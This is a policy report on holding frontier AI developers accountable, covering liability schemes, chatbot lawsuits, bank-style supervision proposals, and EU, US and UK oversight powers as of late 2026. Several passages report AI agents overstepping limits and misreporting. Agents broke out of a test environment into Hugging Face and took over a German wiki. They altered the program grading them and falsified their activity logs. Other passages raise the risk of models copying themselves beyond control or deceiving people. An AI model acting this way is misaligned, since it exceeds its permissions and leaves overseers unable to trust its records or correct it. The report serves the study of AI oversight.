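Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes a way to cover damage that neither the developer nor its insurer could pay for. The company that caused a catastrophe would pay as much as it could, and all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, with the riskiest paying the largest shares. Unlike the nuclear charge, this scheme would take everything the responsible company could pay before charging its rivals.

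The scheme would not directly make the responsible company more careful, because the most it could lose would stay the same. Any improvement would have to come from its rivals. They might inspect one another, form a mutual insurer or share safety methods, as Friedman hopes. They would understand the technology better than most officials. But they might also use their new influence to keep out a small competitor, and inspections might force them to reveal commercial secrets.

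Friedman suggests dividing the bill with a formula like those that set American banks' deposit insurance charges, using measures such as computing power and revenue from AI products. Such quantities are easy to measure, but they reflect a developer's size better than its carelessness. A large company could therefore become much safer and still owe the same share.

Even the whole industry might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Five developers worth $1 trillion each could not cover a third of that, and their shares would probably collapse after a catastrophe. The scheme would extend financial incentives to a wider range of disasters, but not to the very worst.

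### Lawsuits, new laws and insurance in 2026

The first major group of injury suits against developers concerns conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases. The settlement may encourage other companies to be careful, but it leaves no final judgment for courts to follow. Most injury claims settle, which is one reason van der Merwe and his co-authors expected the law to develop slowly.

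OpenAI faces a larger set of claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch before Google. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable precautions. Seven more suits followed on one day in November 2025. In another case, a man killed his mother, and an estate alleges that the chatbot had supported his delusion that she was plotting against him.

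These cases have already produced public allegations about how a developer tested its model, which Ramakrishnan considers a benefit of requiring victims to investigate fault. But they involve identifiable victims and written conversations, so they are much easier to bring than a claim over a cyberattack by an unknown person. Courts also have not yet settled whether AI software is a product, or how far a developer is responsible when someone else misuses it.

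Legislators have moved in both directions, mostly with chatbots in mind:

| Measure | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy | Law |
| California SB 243 | Lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots | Law |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Would let people sue developers under rules like those for defective products | Proposed in 2025 |
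| Florida SB 482 | Would let minors and their guardians claim up to $10,000 per violation by a companion chatbot operator | Proposed for 2026 |
| Connecticut AI law | Lets certification by an approved private body help a company in court, without full protection | Law since spring 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have set common European rules | Abandoned in early 2025 |

None of these measures requires frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the American Law Institute is preparing principles of civil liability for AI, with Ramakrishnan as associate reporter. The institute's summaries of the law often influence judges, so these principles could make court decisions more consistent, but judges would not have to follow them.

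Insurers sell some AI cover. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, that underwriters at Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbot errors, and that some cyber policies now include security failures caused by AI. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims.

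The same newspaper had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though another source said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 3 per cent of a $10 billion accident. Weil and Trout doubt that the market will provide catastrophe cover unless the law requires it, since developers have little reason to insure against damages they could never pay.

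## What would it mean to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised?

Bank-style supervision would give public officials continuing access to the few companies that build the most capable AI models, and the power to delay or stop some of what those companies do. It is well suited to dangers that only the developer can see, but it is much less certain that officials would recognise those dangers in time.

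### Permission to train in return for access

Wills would start with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The ban is mainly a way to get information. An agency usually needs some reason to suspect a company before investigating it. Under this law, a developer that wanted to train a large model would have to open its records even without any suspicion.

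Supervisors would receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could ask for more information about anything that worried them, read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. They would therefore learn about unannounced capabilities and how the developer was using its models internally.

At first, supervisors might only give informal advice and pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could require changes to a model or delay its release, and in an extreme case they could revoke the developer's licence. A delay could also give others time to prepare. Banks and hospitals, for example, might get a few weeks to repair their software before the public could use a model that was very good at finding software flaws.

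Earlier writers had made similar proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for safety standards, for developers to register and report to regulators, and for a supervisory authority that could enforce the standards. Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), sets a stricter test for when such an authority is justified. It accepts that giving officials this much discretion is risky, so it supports supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could actually achieve it.

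On the first condition, Wills argues that other methods leave gaps. Besides the weaknesses of liability, he points out that fixed rules soon go out of date when the technology changes this fast. Occasional audits give officials less chance to build expertise or notice a worrying pattern, and an auditor cannot order a company to change course. Compulsory insurance would not cover losses above the policy limit.

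These are good reasons to want something else, but they do not show that supervision would work. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) points out that regulators always know less than the firms they oversee, and that even people inside AI companies are still learning what their systems can do. Wills answers that officials would learn by supervising. That is reasonable, but it would give them the power to stop a release before they knew much about when to use it.

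### A team for each developer

Wills's proposal could work through occasional inspections or through a permanent team for each company. The argument for permanent teams is that developers concentrate their safety tests around releases, but the most serious dangers may arise earlier, when developers are using their newest models for their own research. A model in internal use could weaken the safety training of its successor or copy itself to computers outside the company's control, or a spy could steal it. An inspector who came once a year, or only before a release, might miss all of this.

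Permanent supervisory teams at banks read frequent reports, meet regularly with managers at every level, and occasionally examine one subject in depth. They mostly check how well the bank manages its risks, rather than managing those risks for it, and look at the underlying data if an answer seems incomplete. At an AI developer, supervisors might review how the safety team reached a decision and then repeat a test that had given a surprising result. A team that stays with one company also learns whom to ask, and both sides have reason to co-operate because they will have to deal with each other again.

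Such teams don't have to work in the company's offices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency places staff in large American banks, while British supervisors tend not to. But American banks took more risk after their regulator closed its nearby field offices, which suggests that supervision is less effective from a distance. Examining a model's inner workings is also safer on the developer's premises, since no copy of the model has to leave the building.

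In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Three to six American companies now work at the frontier of AI, so supervising them with teams of the same size would take 45 to 120 people, a tiny agency by government standards.

A supervisor of AI developers would probably be too small to check much independently. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents of unauthorised access. A team of 20 people, each reading 50 such records a day, would need 141 working days, or nearly seven months, to read them all. If the team instead read 1,000 records chosen at random, and each incident appeared in only one record, it would have about a 3 per cent chance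 of finding any of the four incidents.

The team would therefore depend on automated searches. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that officials can monitor such systems in operation only by automating much of the work, and reports a recommendation that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority develop AI agents for supervision. But a supervisor might have to rent the model for these searches from a company it supervises. The records may also be false. The agents in the OpenAI incident altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs, so supervisors would need records that the agents could not edit.

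Paying for the teams would be easier than staffing them. Financial supervisors commonly charge the firms they oversee, and AI supervisors could do the same. If each person cost $1 million a year, including pay, computing and support, a team of 20 would cost its developer $20 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned that much in less than three hours on average. A compulsory charge is also safer than a contractual fee, because the developer can't stop paying when it dislikes a finding.

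### Is an embedded evaluator a supervisor?

Anthropic has already adopted part of this arrangement voluntarily. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wanted a law to include the practice.

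The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the co-founder's claim that embedded evaluators could check whether a company follows its stated practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". If they can, they would gather much of the information that Wills wants supervisors to have, though supervision requires more than information.

Rosenbacke and colleagues identify three features of bank supervision that Anthropic's plan leaves out: banks cannot choose whether to pay their supervisors, supervisors have a known series of steps from a question to an order, and they can ultimately compel a bank to act. The paper proposes that developers pay evaluators through a common fund run by an independent body. A worried evaluator would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Someone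 who did not answer to the chief executive could stop the developer from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

A contract could create these powers before any law did, and banking offers a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments, examined its members when rumours spread. It published what it found and suspended or expelled banks that failed. But banks needed the clearing house to do business. AI developers depend on no similar body, so a developer that disliked an order might leave the agreement.

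Legal powers are not enough either. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss regulator never used its strongest powers on Credit Suisse. A supervisor that could only revoke a licence or write a critical letter would probably rely on letters, so the powers between those two matter most.

### Should the duties fall on companies or on models?

Wills suggests a threshold of computing power for his ban. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such thresholds are a poor way to decide whom to regulate. They would instead impose legal duties on any company that spends enough on AI, but they take no position on how strict those duties should be.

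The main example is a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Around then, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power after training to think about each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the bill's threshold but beat many leading models at mathematics and coding.

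Computing power is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data. If one model designed a much more efficient successor, they would have to decide whether the law covered the successor even though it took little computing power to train. Companies would have an incentive to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold.

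A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that nobody agrees on how to measure those abilities, and that such a law would give developers a reason not to look for them, as liability does.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately. For example, one might be a very capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, while the other has that information but is too weak to do much with it alone.

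Ball and Ramakrishnan use drugs and banking to illustrate the difference between regulating products and regulating firms. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a pill does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the whole firm. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's products because its safety depends on the developer continuing to monitor it and fix its weaknesses.

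They also reject rules that apply mainly to the uses of AI. Users can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people, and they may be its victims. Such rules would also burden many more businesses. A Texas bill might have required a company to write a risk assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would determine who saw the advertisement.

As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. This threshold is easy for a legislator to understand and exempts small companies. They expect it to need fewer updates than a computing threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

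A spending threshold is the better starting point for supervision, because officials would be watching companies anyway. It is good at catching a new danger when it first appears, but poor at catching it once it spreads to developers who spend less. If the cost of matching a given model halved every year, one that took $2 billion to develop would take $250 million to match three years later, and its new developers would fall outside the law.

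According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk. A rich developer could avoid the rules by finding a training method efficient enough to stay below the computing threshold. Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds every year, partly because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power in future.

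### Risks that several developers share

A team that watches one company closely may not notice that its rivals have the same problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, supervisors concentrated on individual banks and paid too little attention to the links between them. Regulators later added "macro-prudential" tools, which deal with risks that build up across the whole financial system.

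Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI needs both kinds of tools. Developers use similar model designs, overlapping training data, the same cloud providers and many of the same tests and software tools. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may therefore work on another's. An official who receives reports from all the companies can see this pattern, which is not visible from inside any one of them.

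Mehta concentrates on models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable versions and are generally regulated less than models on sale. Company staff, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control to a public coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a specialist group, for example on cyberattacks or biological weapons, with a response plan already in place. This is meant to stop findings from piling up unresolved, as they did at SVB.

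Several of the other proposals adapt the international rules for banks:

| Control on banks | Mehta's equivalent for AI developers |
|---|---|
| More capital against riskier assets | More testing, isolation and outside audits for riskier models |
| Stricter rules for systemically important banks | Stricter rules for developers whose failure or compromise would affect the whole AI sector |
| More capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when capabilities are advancing quickly |
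| Public disclosure of capital and risks | Public disclosure of computing use, safety results and incidents |
| Plans for winding up the bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |

These controls need some measure of how risky a model is. Mehta suggests multiplying the computing power used to train it by two numbers between 0 and 1:

*exposure = computing power × autonomy × reach*

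Autonomy is how freely the model can act, and reach is how many people and systems it could affect. If a model scores 100 for computing power, 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach, its exposure is the product of the three, 10. If the developer then connects the model to most of its own internal systems and reach rises to 0.8, exposure rises to 40, and the developer has to add safeguards.

A second measure counts the hours that testers have spent attacking the model, giving less weight to hours from testers who are not independent or have little access. Mehta's provisional weight is 0.2 for testers who can only send the model questions and 1 for those who can examine its inner workings. If the testers are fully independent, 1,000 hours of sending questions would count as 200, and 300 hours with access to the inner workings would count as 300. A third measure is how consistently the model behaves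 safely under pressure.

Mehta admits that the measures are rough and that developers would try to manipulate them, as banks have done with risk-weighted assets. The exposure score would also be low for a model that its developer believes is isolated, and that belief can be wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be confined to a test environment. Mehta partly deals with this by setting a minimum value for reach once a model is capable enough, but choosing that minimum requires guessing how likely the isolation is to fail.

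The score also measures autonomy and reach against the most advanced system so far. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous in the same year, their autonomy scores would not change. The score could therefore fail to show a shared increase in risk, which a macro-prudential supervisor is supposed to notice, although Mehta would also monitor tests of dangerous capabilities and progress on standard tasks.

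The reporting system looks more useful than the scores for now, because supervisors wouldn't have to calculate how risky two developers were to learn that the same attack had worked against both.

### How far does the comparison with banks hold?

AI has no agreed proxy for risk comparable to a bank's capital, which is an imperfect measure but one that accountants can check. Mehta points out that an AI model's capabilities don't appear on a balance sheet, so there is nothing similar to audit. This strengthens the case for supervision over fixed rules, because a rule needs something to measure, but it also makes supervisors less likely to do well. A bank examiner who is unsure about a risk can ask for more capital against it, whereas an AI supervisor may have to choose between allowing a release and blocking it.

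AI developers have no insured depositors, which removes one traditional reason for supervision but not the main one, harm to outsiders. An AI supervisor may also be able to publish more of its findings, provided that the details do not help attackers, whereas a bank supervisor has to worry that publishing a weakness will start a run. The public could then judge more easily whether the AI supervisor was doing its job.

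Authorities have established ways to deal with a failed bank but none for a failed AI developer, and closing the company might not end the danger. A thief might already have a copy of the model, and a rival that bought the company would acquire the model too. Central banks can lend to a bank that is short of cash, but Mehta notes that nobody has an equivalent remedy once a dangerous AI system has spread. Early intervention is therefore more valuable. The threat to revoke a licence is also less believable, because an official might hesitate to shut down a system that thousands of businesses use every day.

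A bank's owners and its supervisor both want it to survive, even if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. An AI developer could cause a disaster and stay profitable, so its owners and supervisor would have less of a shared interest, which strengthens the case for a public supervisor. Mehta adds that no market continually reprices the risk an AI developer creates. Anthropic now has a public share price, but that price mostly leaves out harm to strangers. A supervisor of AI developers would therefore get less help from the market than a bank supervisor does, and might meet more resistance from managers.

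**Speed.** According to Mehta, AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years. Rapid change is a good argument against fixed rules and yearly audits, but supervision could also be too slow. If a developer deployed a new model every three months, it could deploy two more during a delay as long as the seven months SVB's supervisors spent on an unfinished agreement.

Even people inside the company can be slow to recognise a problem. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026 but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two figures for every new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review defined in advance. If building kept getting faster and checking did not, this would be a warning that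 developers were starting on new models before anyone had answered the questions about the last ones. Neither figure would show that a model was safe. Each developer would also state beforehand which checks had to be finished before it took the next step.

There are so few frontier developers that permanent supervisory teams would be affordable and an official could compare all the companies at once. But having so few cases also makes it harder to learn what works. The Little Rock study compared hundreds of thrifts, and nobody could do the same with five AI companies. AI developers also have more in common with the largest banks, for which the evidence on supervision is weakest.

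On balance, these differences make the case for collecting information stronger for AI developers than for banks, but they also make it less clear that officials would know what to do with the information.

### Objections to supervising AI developers

Critics worry first about regulatory capture, which permanent teams could make more likely. Wills's full paper lists precautions, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and examining the same subject at every company. It also suggests having more than one agency and appointing someone to argue against the prevailing view.

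Examining one subject at several companies is probably the most useful of these, because it would also reveal shared risks. Moving supervisors every five years seems too slow for an industry where a company can change completely in two, but moving them often would destroy the detailed knowledge that justifies a permanent team. The hope of a future job at a bank seems to have little effect on bank supervisors, but supervisors of AI developers could be much more tempted, because employees' shares may be worth millions.

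The difference in pay also makes it harder to recruit experts. Wills replies that a government can offer people public service and the authority to make important decisions. That will attract some experts, and the British, American and European governments already employ machine-learning specialists. A supervisor funded by the industry could also offer higher salaries. But barring staff from returning to the industry for several years would put off many of the candidates the supervisor most needs, so protecting against capture could leave it with less expertise. A shorter ban, covering only the company the person supervised, might be a reasonable compromise.

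A more serious objection is that supervisors could use their power arbitrarily, a risk Wills relies on careful design and good appointments to limit. Mehta goes further and treats the government itself as a possible danger. Officials could use safety reports to track companies' capabilities for purposes other than safety, force developers to build in secret access for intelligence agencies, or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour.

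Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, an oversight board with seats for developers and civil society, appeals to the courts, and an expiry date unless the legislature renews the scheme. These would help, but a board cannot easily protect a supervisor whom the president can dismiss, and *Trump v. Slaughter* may now allow such dismissals at many American agencies. Requiring court approval for every order would be too slow for a fast-moving danger. A law could instead let supervisors stop an activity for perhaps two weeks on their own authority and require a judge's agreement for anything longer.

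Supervisors could also leak secrets or become a target for spies. Wills acknowledges this and calls for strong security. Inspecting models only at the developer's offices would remove much of the risk, and Mehta would keep model files and users' data out of the reports. Supervisors would rarely need a developer's most valuable training methods. They could still reveal what they remembered, but developers already face that risk whenever an employee leaves. Supervisors who checked every developer's defences might prevent more thefts than they caused.

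Wills accepts that an overactive supervisor could block useful products, but argues that officials could begin by watching and advising, and impose strict requirements only if serious risks appeared. Bullock (2026) similarly rejects both leaving developers alone and requiring them to prove a model is safe before proceeding. *Radical Optionality*, an essay he co-wrote, recommends that governments first acquire the expertise and legal powers to gather information, which need not create large barriers to innovation.

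This answers the objection fairly well for information-gathering, though not for the power to delay a release. If a new model would be worth $50 million a day to its users, a 30-day delay would cost them $1.5 billion. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.15 percentage points. Officials could not estimate such a small change with any confidence, so they should have a specific concern before they use the power. Closer supervision at large American banks did not reduce growth or profits, which is mildly reassuring, but those supervisors rarely had to decide whether a new product could be sold.

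The last objection is that supervision would protect the companies already in the lead. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups. A company that had just crossed a $1 billion threshold would pay about 2 per cent of its research budget for a $20 million team, which is unlikely to stop it. Waiting for permission could hurt it more, because an established developer can keep selling its existing models in the meantime.

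The leading companies might also shape what supervisors regard as good practice, since they employ most of the people who know how to test the newest models. A newcomer with a different but equally safe method could then struggle to get approval. Supervisors could reduce this risk by accepting any safeguards that a developer can show to work. They would need enough expertise to judge unfamiliar methods, which is another reason to hire skilled staff before giving them the power to block releases.

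## What powers do governments now have over AI developers?

As of December 2026, only the European Commission has standing powers both to demand non-public information about frontier models and to order a developer to act on it. So far it has used only the power to request information. American states mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, while the British government tests models only if their developers agree.

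### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". A model normally belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce risks including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control over the model.

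These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year, so until then it needed a company's consent to examine a model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was still under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said that once its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed.

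The European Commission's powers over AI developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission says its AI Office can now request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that officials may interview a company's staff during an investigation. TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, wherever the company is headquartered.

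The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026, 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. Losing access to the European market could cost more. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales came from Europe, losing them for two months would cost it nearly $2.3 billion. An industry executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) also expected that an order to stop using a system would hurt more than a fine.

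But keeping a model off the European market does not stop its developer from using it elsewhere. The Commission's list of powers does not expressly include halting a training run or stopping a company from using a model for its own research in California. Wills wanted permanent supervisory teams partly because the most serious dangers may arise during training and internal use.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

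The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that the Act may not cover unreleased models. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duties for systemic-risk models apply once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it had never released.

Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover models in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

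On that interpretation, the Commission's authority would begin when containment failed. It could investigate the break-in and demand changes, but it would have had no clear right to inspect the test environment beforehand. The companies may challenge the interpretation in court.

According to TNW, the Act also sets no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour that has no concrete consequence. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, but they stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable damage. OpenAI still filed a report. Supervisors could learn from such near misses with the least harm done.

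### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent separate questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

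By November all the leading developers had answered, and the Commission was analysing their replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

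ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. A legal duty to report incidents does not help when the developer has not noticed them.

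In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the two companies. But in November, Virkkunen said the Commission might open investigations later. By early December, the Commission had not announced any compulsory model evaluation, corrective order or fine.

Four months is too short to call this a failure, and asking questions first is sensible. The AI Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and intends to use its powers when these are not enough. The danger is that the dialogues continue after they have stopped producing results. At SVB, supervisors were still drafting an enforcement agreement when the bank failed.

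Uuk also describes an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company has used.

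The Commission has few staff to exercise these powers. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites Virkkunen's statement that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico's reporting, reported that the unit had 37 officials when the powers took effect. AP reported that 38 additional people would begin monitoring AI companies, though these may be largely the same team.

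Forty people would fill two teams of the size that the Federal Reserve assigned to each of its largest banks. The unit has to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers, so it cannot keep a permanent team of that size at each one. It has also struggled to recruit, and had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 until the end of 2025. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

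A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain to the Commission about that company. People with inside knowledge can also report violations and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. An engineer might use it to reveal a problem that a developer left out of its formal reply, so the inbox is a partial, less expensive substitute for having officials on site.

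### Three American disclosure laws

Only one of the three main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53, is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits.

Their main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, publish information about new models when it releases them, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

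| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
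| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws go further than the AI Act in one respect. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. California has a similar requirement. State officials should therefore hear about some models that a company has not released.

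However, they receive only the developer's own summary. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand their agents' unauthorised activity, so an honest summary written in June 2026 might have left it out. A supervisor who could read the underlying records might have seen the problem earlier.

Illinois partly addresses this weakness by requiring an independent auditor to check each large developer's compliance every year from 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the law also sets terms for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the laws in California and New York, which generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. But each developer writes its own framework, so a company could comply fully with a weak one.

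The fines are too small to deter a large developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes. A violation could still be expensive if it damaged the company's reputation or helped a victim show negligence in court. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. A penalty after a violation is also very different from the power to delay a release while somebody investigates a concern.

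### How much has New York borrowed from bank supervision?

New York has put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department was the state supervisor of Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023. Under the law's definition, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office reports to the superintendent of financial services and can make rules to implement the Act. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department gains direct authority over large AI developers, including those outside finance.

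The funding also follows the banking model. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay a proportionate share of its running costs, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The office will publish an annual report on AI safety from 2028.

So New York has borrowed the institution and its funding method, but much less of the supervision. The AI office will receive statements and incident reports, and it shares enforcement with the Attorney General. It has no express power to test a model or hold back its release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rule-making authority as broad, so the office might demand more detailed information over time.

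Placing the office within the department has advantages, because the department already knows how to handle confidential information and deal with companies that know more than it does. But its experience is with financial accounts, and someone who can spot a badly run bank may not know how to judge a test of a model that behaves deceptively. The office will need to hire AI specialists, who are scarce even at the Commission.

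### Federal agencies

No federal law gives an agency continuing oversight of frontier developers. The Commerce Department's testing body, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, works through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024. The centre can examine a model on terms the developer accepts, but it cannot forbid its release. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

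The Federal Trade Commission can order a company to hand over documents and can sue it for unfair or deceptive business practices, although Congress did not design these powers for AI safety. On 30 September 2026 Reuters reported that an official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency might have a case against a company that told customers its tests were securely isolated when it knew they were not. It would find it harder to act against a company that had described a dangerous model accurately.

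The inquiry could therefore reveal much about past conduct without giving officials a way to stop the next risky project. The president is now free to dismiss the agency's commissioners, which also makes the inquiry more vulnerable to politics. Several states are also investigating, according to Virkkunen.

The US administration has shown little interest in outside oversight. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, citing Politico, reports that the administration declined to back a French plan for G7 countries to test advanced models and share information about incidents. A White House official expressed concern about unnecessary bureaucracy and pointed instead to the president's Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together.

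That could change after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business group has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Another proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's original version would replace the state laws on frontier safety. If that version passed, New York's office might lose much of its purpose soon after opening. A revised version would reportedly override only the less strict state laws.

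### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a well-regarded body within the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models, sometimes before release. It has no power to compel anyone, so it tests models only when developers let it.

Testing by consent has some advantages. A developer may share more with a friendly technical team than with an official who could fine it, and a test before release can reveal a problem in time to fix it.

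But the institute cannot demand access to a particular model, read a company's internal records or require the company to fix problems the tests find. A developer that disliked the results could offer less access next time, which gives the institute some reason to stay on good terms with developers, much as an auditor has with a paying client. The government's September update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill, though a parliamentary committee called that month for comprehensive legislation and a single regulator.

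### Which of these powers amount to supervision?

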